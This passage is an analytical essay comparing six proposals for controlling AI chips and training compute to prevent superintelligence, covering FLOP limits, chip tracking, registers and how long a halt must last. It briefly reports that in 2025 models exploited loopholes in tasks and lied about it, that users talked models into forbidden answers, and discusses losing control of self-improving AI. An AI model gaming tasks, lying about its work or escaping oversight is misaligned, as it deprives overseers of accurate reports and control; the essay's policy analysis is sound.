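# Controlling AI chips and training compute to prevent superintelligence: the proposals of 2024 and 2025 compared

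## The proposals and the measures they rely on

Companies build the most capable AI systems by running enormous computations on tens of thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Some researchers fear that these computations, if they keep growing, will produce superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. Other people worry more that a rival state will build it first, or that terrorists will obtain a system that can help them make a biological weapon. These fears lead to different policies, but all of them rely on controlling the chips and how much computation anyone may do with them. Because very few firms can make the chips, a government with that control can influence who builds dangerous AI and whether anyone does.

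Governments already regulate AI chips and training compute to a limited extent. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes two American examples. Export rules from October 2022 stopped sales to China of the chips most relevant to AI. An executive order from October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, required companies to report any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Between June 2024 and November 2025, six documents proposed going much further.

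### The six documents

Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than humans. By the time he published his essays, he had founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans across cognitive tasks), as Axios reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he expects a race with China and wants the American projects secured against spies, but he does not ask for a halt. He says he drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip.

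*A Narrow Path*, announced by Andrea Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024), takes nearly the opposite position. The plan comes from ControlAI, an advocacy group that campaigns against building superintelligence.

Two more documents appeared in March 2025. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the language of nuclear strategy and combines deterrence between great powers with controls to keep chips from terrorists and small rogue states. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, argues that humanity should not build superhuman general AI at all. He heads the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause.

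*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button". Six of its eight authors have no affiliation, one belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, and the project lead worked through AI Safety Camp, a volunteer research programme. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a whole treaty, article by article. Its authors belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades.

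| Document | Form | Intended readers | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | Series of essays, 165 pages | General public | June 2024; the PDF carries an update of 6 June |
| Miotti and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* | Online plan in three phases | Policymakers | October 2024 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, *Superintelligence Strategy* | Strategy paper | National-security officials and experts | March 2025; "Expert Version" revised 14 April 2025 |
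| Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* | Long essay with appendixes | General public | 5 March 2025, as the fourth version of a paper from November 2023 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, "Pause Button" | White paper | Policymakers, chipmakers, AI labs, international bodies | June 2025; revised 2 September 2025 |
| Scher and colleagues, draft agreement | Treaty text with commentary | Governance researchers and policymakers | November 2025; shorter conference version 2026 |

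In the 2026 version, Scher and colleagues omit the appendices, including the treaty text. They add a reference to a public statement from late 2025, in which tens of thousands of signatories called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

The six documents draw on one another. The Pause Button paper, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, took most of its mechanisms from earlier work at MIRI. The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, cites that paper and Aguirre's essay as plans of the same type as its own, and classes Aschenbrenner's among plans to "race ahead while slowing opponents". The support of both the MIRI draft and the Pause Button paper for a chip registry is therefore close to a single opinion. Agreement from Hendrycks and colleagues carries more weight, because they do not propose a halt but still want states to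 know reliably where high-end chips are.

Similar plans continued to appear after the MIRI draft. Axios' *First look* (2026) covers one from July 2026 by six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who had both given feedback on the MIRI draft. The plan would spread the development of superintelligence over many years. It also depends on knowing where the chips are, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes American and Chinese auditors at declared data centres and in chip factories.

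### What there is to count

The systems at issue are neural networks, mathematical structures that turn an input, such as a question, into an output. How they do this depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, a computer repeatedly adjusts those weights to improve the network's score on a task, such as predicting the next word of a text. The first training run, usually very large, is called pre-training. Later runs that adjust the same weights further, for instance by rewarding good answers, are called post-training. Running the finished model to get outputs is called inference. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model or train it further without repeating the expensive training that produced them.

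Compute, short for computing power, is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Aguirre estimates that training models like GPT-4 takes 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take all of humanity around a billion years at one calculation per person every five seconds. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip or data centre performs it. A law can limit the size of a training run by capping FLOP, or the size of the machine by capping FLOP/s.

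Chips perform more operations per second when they use shorter numbers, so a rule has to define how it counts operations. Scher and colleagues count either the raw total or the equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. If they counted only the 16-bit equivalent, a developer could switch to 8-bit numbers and report half the computation.

These proposals measure hardware in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia that performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a chip that runs twice as fast counts as two. Memory and the links between chips also affect how well a cluster trains AI models. Scher and colleagues judge that these matter less than raw speed. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use them only for secondary checks because they consider them too complicated to serve as a clear trigger.

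A worked example from the MIRI draft shows how the two units fit together. Take 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Run them on 8-bit numbers, which doubles their speed, and assume 50 percent utilisation, meaning that the chips spend half of their theoretical capacity on useful work:

16 × (990 × 10¹² FLOP/s) × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

At that rate, a training run of 10²² FLOP takes about 7.3 days, and one of 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundred times larger, takes about two years. The draft calls these assumptions realistic but optimistic, so an actual run would probably take longer. It uses this example because the proposed treaty would start monitoring training at 10²² FLOP and forbid it above 10²⁴.

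The same arithmetic shows why serious AI development is hard to do in a small, hidden facility. Aguirre cites an estimate that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Sixteen H100s would need 40 years to do that much computation. On the same assumptions, a cluster of 20,000, like those Amazon's cloud business had announced by early 2024, would finish in under two weeks and draw more than 25 megawatts.

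Running a trained model takes far less computation than training it. Aguirre roughly estimates that a model of this class needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to produce text as fast as a human processes it, so the 16 chips that would take four decades to train GPT-4 could in theory run a copy of it at human speed immediately. Newer "reasoning" models can need much more for inference, since they do better the more computation they use on a question. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each puzzle of one reasoning test, and the upper figure would take those 16 chips a week. A limit on training FLOP does not restrict the computation used for inference.

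### Why regulators reach for chips

Data and algorithms matter to AI as much as compute does, and all three need skilled people. Sastry and colleagues, 19 authors from universities, think tanks and OpenAI, argue that compute is still the best target for regulation, and they give four reasons.

Large clusters are detectable because they fill buildings the size of several football fields, need permits and their own power supply, and cost up to several billion dollars. Chips are also excludable, because a chip in use by one user is unavailable to others, and whoever holds it can cut a user off. Ideas can't be controlled this way, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Chips can be counted and their speeds are published, whereas no one has a good measure of research talent. Few firms make chips, and a single company, TSMC in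 Taiwan, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties. They rate data and algorithms "low" on detectability and no higher than "medium" on the other three. These ratings are judgments and aren't based on measurement, but it is hard to see a case for reversing them.

Regulators in most industries control how people use a product, not how it is developed. They argue that for the gravest risks from AI, regulating use comes too late. A copy of a model runs on few chips, so regulators will miss many of its uses. Thieves can steal the weights of an unreleased model. Even a single small-scale use can do widespread damage, for example if someone designs a pathogen with the model and shares the design. Training is the last stage that is large enough for regulators to detect.

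Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips with uranium, because states that secured uranium could set rules, negotiate treaties and limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The comparison is useful, but it makes controlling chips look easier than it is. Most AI compute goes to inference for ordinary customers (Amazon's cloud business once put the share at 90 percent), and many data centres do no AI work at all, so an inspector who finds a large data centre still does not know what its chips are doing. Sastry and colleagues make the same point, and add that an operator could hide a site underground, though nobody had yet demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer.

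They list other problems too. Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and a small specialised model, say for biology, may be dangerous while using too little compute for any general limit to catch. Licensing could entrench the largest companies. Monitoring could expose private data and trade secrets, and export controls may push China to build its own chip industry sooner. They advise governing only industrial-scale computing. The MIRI draft would require monitoring of any cluster with more than half a million dollars' worth of chips, which is not obviously industrial. MIRI set the threshold this low partly because it expects the amount of compute that counts as dangerous to fall.

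### Why a fixed limit ages

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets out of a given amount of training compute. It rises when researchers find a better network design, a better training method or, if the term is defined broadly, better data. The standard example is the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Sastry and colleagues point out that its inventors used about as much data and compute as others already had, but got much more from them. Aschenbrenner treats efficiency gains as driving progress about as much as growth in compute does.

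Better training methods weaken any law written in FLOP, because the law limits the compute used to train a model, while the danger comes from what the model can do. Suppose a capability takes 10²⁴ FLOP today, and new methods later halve that. A ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would then permit models that would once have needed twice the legal amount. Sixteen H100s, which used to need two years to reach the old capability, would need one, so inspectors would have to find clusters half the size to give the same assurance as before. Scher and colleagues conclude that if nothing interrupts this trend, ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous, and monitoring data centres will no longer be enough.

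The proposals limit training compute as a substitute for limiting capability, because nobody can reliably tell what a model will be able to do before training it. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise the compute limit regularly, and also whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. This keeps the limit up to date, but the panel learns that the old limit was too high only after someone has trained a model that shows this.

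## Deciding whom to stop and for how long

A limit on training compute becomes less effective as training methods improve, so its designers need to know how long it has to work. That depends on who might do the harm and what would end the danger. A government that fears an engineered virus may need controls only until it has stockpiled protective equipment and hardened its hospitals. But if it expects superintelligence to escape human control, it needs them until somebody learns how to build superintelligence safely, and nobody knows when that will be.

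### Terrorists, China or everyone

Hendrycks and colleagues treat great powers and rogue actors differently. Great powers respond to threats, so each can deter the others from a bid for dominance by being ready to sabotage it. Terrorist groups and small pariah states are less predictable, so Hendrycks and colleagues would deny them high-end chips and the weights of any model that could help make a weapon of mass destruction.

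Superintelligence Strategy bases its case for denial on the balance between attack and defence. It would let a technology spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and it considers restrictions debatable if the technology helps attackers but does only local harm. It would limit technology that favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe, and it puts AI that can design pathogens or hack infrastructure in this class. A virus copies itself faster than anyone can develop a cure. Water and power systems often run software that has gone years or decades without a security fix, and an attacker needs to find only one hole. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise, killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with sarin in 1995, and the paper predicts that a similar group with AI help would do far worse. It also calls for preventing any individual from releasing a capable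 AI agent without safeguards, since one release could be enough to lose control.

They do not try to keep China from having capable AI, but they want it to guard its chips as carefully as the United States guards its own, for the same reason that Washington helped Russia secure its uranium after the Soviet Union collapsed. Their division between great powers and rogue actors is not perfectly clean, however, because their example of smuggling is a company in Singapore that gets chips under a valid licence and reroutes them to China, a great power.

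Aschenbrenner sees China as the main party to hold back. He wants the United States and its allies to reach superintelligence first, and he wants to stop China from catching up by stealing model weights and research secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues cite his essays as a call to seize a "strategic monopoly". They think an American crash project would provoke the conflict it is supposed to prevent, because China could find the site by satellite and hit it with missiles, and would not wait for the project to finish.

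The remaining proposals apply to everyone, including the governments that sign up first. In 2025, Scher and colleagues roughly estimated that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China stopped together but let others continue, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition that includes nearly every other state and suppresses dangerous development outside it.

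Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it, and because a treaty without verification would leave each side suspecting the other of secret work. Scher and colleagues answer the verification objection well, since most of their draft consists of ways to check compliance. Their answer on military demand is weaker. They accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, but they believe that leaders who understood the risk of extinction would act. Whether a state can safely seek a halt that covers everyone depends largely on whether that belief is right.

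None of these proposals would stop all AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre classifies systems by three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is intelligent in one narrow field. He considers systems with only one of the properties the least problematic. Those with two need serious management, and those with all three, full AGI and superintelligence, should not be built. Scher and colleagues also exempt specialised uses such as self-driving cars. In *A Narrow Path*, Miotti and colleagues would prohibit AI that improves AI, AI that can break out of its environment, AI whose abilities its developers cannot bound, and AI with superhuman general intelligence. The ban on AI that improves AI would probably be the hardest of these to win support for, because it covers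 a good deal of ordinary software research.

### Buying time for defences

Hendrycks and colleagues have two clocks running, one for rogue actors and one for rival states.

They call keeping chips and weights from rogue actors "not a permanent solution", but it gives governments time to make society more resilient, for example by stockpiling protective equipment and strengthening critical infrastructure. They expect such measures to become politically easier once AI is a prominent issue and is making countries richer. They don't say how many years are needed, but a determined government could make much progress on these measures in several years.

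This works better against some of the threats the paper describes than others. Masks are useful whichever virus an attacker designs, so stockpiling them is a real gain. Old software in water plants is harder to protect, because operators cannot always interrupt service to install a fix, and some of the companies that wrote the software no longer exist. The paper also points out that many viruses still have no cure, and that the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American programme to shoot down incoming missiles, never made nuclear attack harmless despite heavy spending. If attackers keep their advantage in biology, resilience will reduce deaths, but the reason for the controls will remain. Scher and colleagues go further, arguing that even where defence eventually wins, there will probably be a period when AI can attack systems that nobody has yet secured, and that superintelligence could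 produce whole new classes of weapon.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff between rival states to last for decades. They want it to end in a slow, multilaterally supervised "intelligence recursion". In a recursion, AI systems do AI research and design their own successors with no humans in the loop. They give the example of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They consider loss of control highly likely if anyone runs such a process at full speed. They hope that AI will make the great powers wealthier and more dependent on trade with each other, and that tensions will ease. States would then run the process slowly, accept very little risk and negotiate how to share the benefits.

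But easing tensions does not make a recursion controllable. When scientists on the Manhattan Project feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues want the tolerance for losing control of AI to stay near that figure. Yet they call current methods for controlling even individual systems "only moderately dependable", and they say that nobody can repeatedly test the later stages of a recursion at scale without risking disaster. Détente would usefully remove the pressure to gamble, but a government that held to three in a million would also have to wait for much better evidence about control, and nothing in the paper suggests that this evidence will arrive within a decade or two. Hendrycks and colleagues may therefore be unable to keep to their risk tolerance and also avoid a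 decades-long standoff.

They could reply that the slow recursion will produce the missing methods, since they expect AI systems to research better safeguards along the way. That is possible, but it means starting the recursion before the problem is solved and relying on those systems to help solve it.

### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner relies on the same kind of help but expects everything to happen faster. He thinks automated researchers could compress a decade of progress in AI algorithms into a year or less. On that timetable, a two-month lead over China would leave no room for caution. With a lead of a year or two, the American project could slow down at the dangerous moment and spend some of that time on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue what people want. A few months could matter a great deal if machines were doing most of the research.

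Scher and colleagues think this plan might work if AI companies were far more careful than they are, but they would not rely heavily on it. The first systems able to do research at a human level may be too weak to solve alignment quickly. More capable ones would have a better chance, but building them means taking more of the risk that the research is supposed to remove. Developers would also have to trust the early systems, or find a way to get honest work out of systems they did not trust. When the draft came out in 2025, no AI company had published a detailed plan for doing this.

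The lead may also be too small. Scher and colleagues estimate it at six months, a quarter to a half of what Aschenbrenner wants. Both figures are rough, and a lead in released models is not the same as a lead in secret research. But if the estimate is roughly right, security and export controls would have to widen the gap with China before anybody could use the lead, which is harder than keeping the gap from closing.

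Aschenbrenner expects the United States and a close group of democratic allies to win a short race to superintelligence, and then to offer a wider group of countries its peaceful benefits and a promise not to attack them. In return, these countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. His model is the nuclear nonproliferation regime, in which states gave up weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear power, and American military strength backed the bargain. This amounts to a halt for everyone except the winners, with no end date. He needs his controls on China to work for only a few years because he expects superintelligence to enforce the rules afterwards. Both the offer and its enforcement depend on the winners being able to control superintelligence.

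The plan that Kokotajlo, Larsen and their co-authors published in July 2026 allows more time. Larsen told Axios that they want development spread over "maybe a decade or so", rather than the single year it might take on the current course. This would give human researchers and governments time to react between steps, which Aschenbrenner's few months would hardly allow.

### Twenty years, or until the science exists

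Miotti and colleagues divide *A Narrow Path* into three phases. In Phase 0, countries would immediately pass laws and set up institutions that should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1 would add international institutions to stop rivalry between states or secret projects from making the controls collapse. In Phase 2, researchers would develop a science of intelligence, including ways to measure it, and engineering methods that make powerful AI safe by design.

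The later phases best explain the figure of 20 years. States need years to negotiate a treaty and build an organisation that can enforce it. A science of intelligence hardly exists yet, and the engineering would have to follow the science. A pause of two or three years would end before any of this was ready. Still, 20 years is a round number and a minimum, since the plan is meant to solve the problem for "at least" that long. Superintelligence will not become safe just because 20 years have passed. If the science isn't ready by then, the institutions from Phase 1 will have to keep the ban in place, so the plan depends on them.

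Some people who heard Miotti discuss the plan in November 2024 worried about the order of the phases. Wood (2024) published their questions with draft answers in *The Narrow Path*. One listener feared that a few states or individuals could entrench themselves in power while everyone waited for Phase 1. Robert Whitfield, chair of trustees at the One World Trust, replied that work on the phases can overlap but that the pause has to come first. Another listener objected to the vetoes that major members would hold on the Phase 1 executive board, and blamed the veto for the failure of the 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy.

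Whitfield's answer was two treaties. States could agree on the first much more quickly if it left the vetoes unchanged, and it would only need to be good enough for Phase 0. A stronger agreement, modelled on the American Baruch Plan of 1946, would then cover the long term. This is sensible, but if negotiations over the second treaty stall, states will have to rely on the weaker first one for more than it was designed to do. ControlAI has meanwhile started with national law. *The Direct Institutional Plan* describes the group's draft bills for Britain and the United States and calls for a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence.

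Scher and colleagues set no end date for the halt. They want it to continue until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they are unsure it would be enough, partly because trained models are so poorly understood. Nobody can reliably tell from a model's weights why it made a particular choice or how it would act in a new situation. Developers have also failed at easier tasks. In 2025, despite their efforts, users could still talk leading models into giving forbidden answers, and models exploited loopholes in their tasks and lied about it. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a mistake.

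Even if someone solved alignment in the second year of the halt, Scher and colleagues would still want time to deal with mass unemployment, deliberate misuse and the concentration of power in whoever controls the technology. They also favour a long halt because leaders can end it early if they come to think the danger has passed. If leaders agreed to five years and then found they needed ten, they would have to renegotiate, perhaps with a rival that had spent the fifth year preparing to restart.

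Their suggested conditions for lifting the halt are more concrete than anything in the other proposals:

- Alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving the problems in their field, and there is an established consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence.
- Strong controls exist against misuse and against the spread of dangerous systems.
- A cautious AI development project is running under global monitoring.

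Leaders could add conditions on unemployment, power or international stability, but the proposal doesn't specify the details. The preamble to the related *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise opposes creating superintelligence "under present conditions", which leaves open the possibility of creating it later.

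It is unclear how researchers could meet the track-record condition. The halt forbids training more capable general systems, and the paper expects the decisive problems to appear only in such systems. Alignment researchers could therefore succeed for 20 years on weak models and still not know whether their methods work on strong ones. The monitored project may solve this problem if it raises capability in small steps and stops when something goes wrong. But the project would then be the first stage of lifting the halt, and somebody would have to decide to begin it on incomplete evidence. Under the draft, the agreement is governed by an Executive Council initially made up of the United States and China, so those two governments would probably make that decision.

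They might also end the halt for a bad reason. Scher and colleagues foresee leaders suspecting a secret project and having to choose between letting it continue and leaving the agreement so they can build superintelligence first. Leaders would have to avoid that choice for three decades, while governments change, more countries learn to make advanced chips, and a party could withdraw with little notice. Some critics of a long halt would therefore rather get useful safety research soon from systems somewhat stronger than today's, while there are still few developers to coordinate.

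This disagreement stems from another about how much worse a Chinese superintelligence would be than an American one. If it would be much worse, giving up the American lead is a major sacrifice, and Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement gives it up. If neither country could control what it built, the lead is worth very little.

Aguirre also proposes a ban with no fixed end date. His scheme forbids the most powerful systems until states agree internationally to raise the compute limit. It specifies who may lift the ban but not what conditions should be met first. The public statement of late 2025 came closer to specifying those conditions, since it required scientific agreement and public support.

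Aguirre's example of how to begin includes another way the pause could end. In *Keep the Future Human*, the American government would ask companies to stop training runs above the limit and press other countries to do the same, warning those countries that the American pause might end if they refused. This makes sense as a bargaining tactic, since a country that fears losing a race has a reason to join. But it is an odd response to the danger, because a foreign refusal makes uncontrolled AI more likely and an American restart would make it more likely still. If Aguirre is right that nobody could control superintelligence, Washington should not want to carry out its threat, and other governments can work that out.

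### What a long halt asks of a control

A control that only has to delay an adversary by a few years can work even if some chips get past it. Suppose chip tracking and export checks force a terrorist group to spend three extra years assembling what it needs. If hospitals and power companies use those years well, the controls have worked even though the group eventually succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues design for this kind of delay by layering many imperfect measures, and they promise only that security features in chips will reduce the expected number of working chips that smugglers obtain.

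Small yearly risks add up when a halt has to last for decades. If a regime has a 5 percent chance of failing each year, independent of other years, its chance of surviving five years is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. This falls to 36 percent over 20 years and 21 percent over 30. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting five years, a regime must keep its yearly risk to about 2.1 percent. The limit is 0.5 percent for 20 years and 0.35 percent for 30, which is about a sixth of the five-year limit. No one has measured the yearly risk for AI controls. It would rise over time as cheaper training gives cheats more opportunities, so assuming a constant risk understates the difficulty of a long halt.

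The consequences of a failure also differ. A terrorist group that gets past the controls may carry out a horrifying attack, but governments can respond and repair the system. If Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, governments would have no chance to do this after a complete failure.

Stopping only rogue actors is in one respect harder than preventing anyone from building superintelligence. Building superintelligence takes large clusters that inspectors can find, but a terrorist group can steal or download a finished model and run it on a few chips. So although a government that cares only about rogue actors can accept a shorter period of control, it has to worry about much smaller quantities of hardware and about every copy of a dangerous model.

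The open-ended halts fit the threat their proposals describe better than the other durations do, because no one can predict when an unsolved scientific problem will be solved. They also place the greatest demands on the controls. The proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues demands less of them, and its short period is convincing for threats that stockpiles and repairs can reduce, but less so for pathogens or for the eventual recursion. Aschenbrenner's period of a few years makes sense only if AI can do most of the alignment research in that time.

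| Proposal | Target and what it loses | Duration | Reason for the duration | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | China: stolen weights, research secrets and the chance to catch up; later, all states outside the winning coalition | A lead of one to two years; no end date for the later regime | Time for alignment work during very rapid progress | American-led superintelligence ends the race; the later regime has no stated end |
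| Miotti and colleagues | Everyone: superintelligence and the abilities that lead to it | At least 20 years | Time to build lasting institutions and a science of intelligence | Methods that keep transformative AI under human control |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, on rogue actors | Terrorists and small pariah states: high-end chips and dangerous weights | Temporary, with no figure | Time to make society more resilient | Better defences, to the extent that they work |
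| Hendrycks and colleagues, on rival states | Great powers: any bid for dominance through AI | Not decades | Time for tensions to ease and transparency to grow | Slow, jointly supervised development of superintelligence |
| Aguirre | Everyone: full AGI and superintelligence | No fixed date | Nobody can control such systems | International agreement to raise the limit; the American pause could also end if others refuse to join |
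| Scher and colleagues | Everyone: large training runs and research that leads towards superintelligence | As long as necessary, potentially decades | Alignment may be very hard, and social problems also need time | Proven alignment methods, controls on misuse and a monitored global project |

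## Finding existing chips and tracking new ones

To keep count of AI chips, a government has to track new chips as they leave the factory and find the ones that companies, universities and smugglers already own. Tracking new chips is easier, because nearly all advanced chips come from a few factories. It would also soon cover most of the world's AI computing power. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that this total tripled in 2025, so a government that had tracked every new chip since that January would by December have known where about two-thirds of it was.

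### Following new chips

Hendrycks and colleagues would require anyone selling high-end AI chips to apply for an export licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Companies with a good record might be exempt, as long as they told the authorities about every resale or move. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which already runs American export controls, could handle the applications, so the scheme could start quickly. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), already includes some of the legal text, which would add a notification requirement for AI chips to the export regulations.

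A licence only records where chips should go. Hendrycks and colleagues would therefore send more officers to visit buyers and compare the chips on site with the declared inventory. Between visits, tamper-evident cameras in the data centres would confirm that the chips were still there. Anyone holding diverted chips could face a fine, criminal charges or a ban on future shipments. When an owner declared a chip broken or obsolete, officials would verify its disposal so that owners could not write off working chips and quietly sell them.

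The scheme begins at the sale, so it depends on honest sellers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that American prosecutors have accused several employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent them on to China. The allegations were unproven when Epoch published its report. If they are true, a licence form that Supermicro filled in would not have revealed the diversion, because its own staff arranged it.

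Under Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would track AI chips from the factory onward. An AI chip combines a logic chip, which does the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep it running. Inspectors would monitor the making of both parts, then follow the chip through testing, packaging, assembly into a server, sale and installation in a declared data centre. If inspectors could not track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips until they could.

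The draft's precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors watch the gates of former missile plants for 13 years. They could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Watching the gates of a chip factory would achieve much less, because AI chips are small and their casing does not show what they can do. Inspectors inside the factory could identify them more easily. Scher and colleagues note that current AI chips can be distinguished from phone chips by their large memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

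Memory shipments also provide a check on the chip register. If suppliers ship enough HBM for a million AI chips but the register lists only 900,000, someone has to explain the difference. Outsiders can already do a rough version of this accounting. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a tool that estimates how much of the world's advanced logic, memory and packaging capacity the leading chip designers use.

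The draft restricts chips less than the machines that make them. Members could normally sell chips to each other, but not to outsiders. Selling chipmaking equipment, even to another member, would require the consent of the whole Executive Council, including the United States and China. A chip is useful for a few years, while a factory can keep making chips for many more. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

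The Executive Council could also cap the world's yearly output of AI chips, leaving enough to replace old ones and allow modest growth for approved uses. The draft makes this cap optional, which looks like a mistake. A larger stock of chips would shorten a breakout (a rush to build the forbidden system before others can react), even if every chip were registered. If the registered stock kept tripling every year, then after two years a country that left the agreement with the same share of the world's chips would have nine times as many, and could finish a given training run in about a ninth of the time.

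If tracking proved impossible, Scher and colleagues would consider banning the production of new AI chips. That would remove the risk of new chips being diverted, but the world would lose the benefits they might have brought by running existing models. Inspectors would still have to visit the factories to check that production had stopped.

### How much of the supply chain lies outside China

The case for factory inspections rests on how concentrated the supply chain is, which Scher and colleagues describe as it stood in 2025. Nvidia designed the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC made around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and probably only two or three of its plants ran the process that most AI chips used. ASML, a Dutch company, was the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three firms dominated HBM.

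Chip design has since become less concentrated. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* overview. Together they had the computing power of two million H100s, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments. New designers add little work for the inspectors, who watch factories, if they use the same plants as everyone else.

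Chinese production is a bigger problem, since China has its own chip designers and factories. Huawei runs a data centre on its Ascend chips at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the site had 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch also used customs records to work out where AI compute has ended up since 2022. About 10 percent went to China, including the chips China made itself, and 72 percent went to the United States.

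Epoch's smuggling report implies that legal imports and domestic production together gave China about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 220,000 of those were H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules, so China's own factories cannot have contributed much more than a million, or about 5 percent of the world's stock.

Whether 5 percent is a lot depends on the plan. It is encouraging for Aschenbrenner, because a country that relied on its own chips would have far fewer than its rival. It matters little to Hendrycks and colleagues, who only want China to guard its chips well. It is far too much for a halt that covers everyone. A million H100-equivalents would fill a hundred data centres of 10,000 chips each, and each data centre could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, in a little over a day.

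So the halt needs inspectors inside Chinese factories, and other countries cannot use the supply chain to put them there without Beijing's agreement. Beijing also has a strong reason to keep expanding those factories. An estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* coverage puts China at 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. The MIRI draft would let Washington veto any sale of chipmaking machines to China, which would preserve that exposure throughout the halt.

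### Declaring the chips that already exist

Scher and colleagues argue that governments should not ignore existing chips, even if tracking new ones would soon cover most of the world's compute, because the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. In the example of a scheme that began in January 2025, the untracked third would have amounted to 5 to 7 million H100-equivalents. They also would not rely on owners to come forward voluntarily, since some would refuse, and the US and Chinese governments would each suspect the other of hiding chips.

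Article V of their draft covers any set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, if the chips share a site, have a fast connection or work on the same job. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would qualify if they were in the same building. Members would have 120 days to find all such clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, how they connect, and their serial numbers where available.

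Members would update the register at least every 90 days. They would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving AI chips, even within their own borders. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified that they had been destroyed, and owners could not salvage the parts without permission.

Owners would keep their chips, and a data centre with more than 10,000 of them could normally stay where it was and be monitored. A company with a few hundred chips would have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could make this easier by offering cheap electricity or buying the chips. In the United States they might have to pay anyway, because the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property.

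Inspectors cannot constantly watch thousands of small sites, so a list of the chips' addresses would not be enough. Until chips have secure built-in monitoring, Scher and colleagues see no alternative to moving them to large sites, short of destroying them. Large sites are also easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement. However, moving the chips is expensive, unpopular and much more complicated than keeping a list.

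### Why the line is at 16 chips

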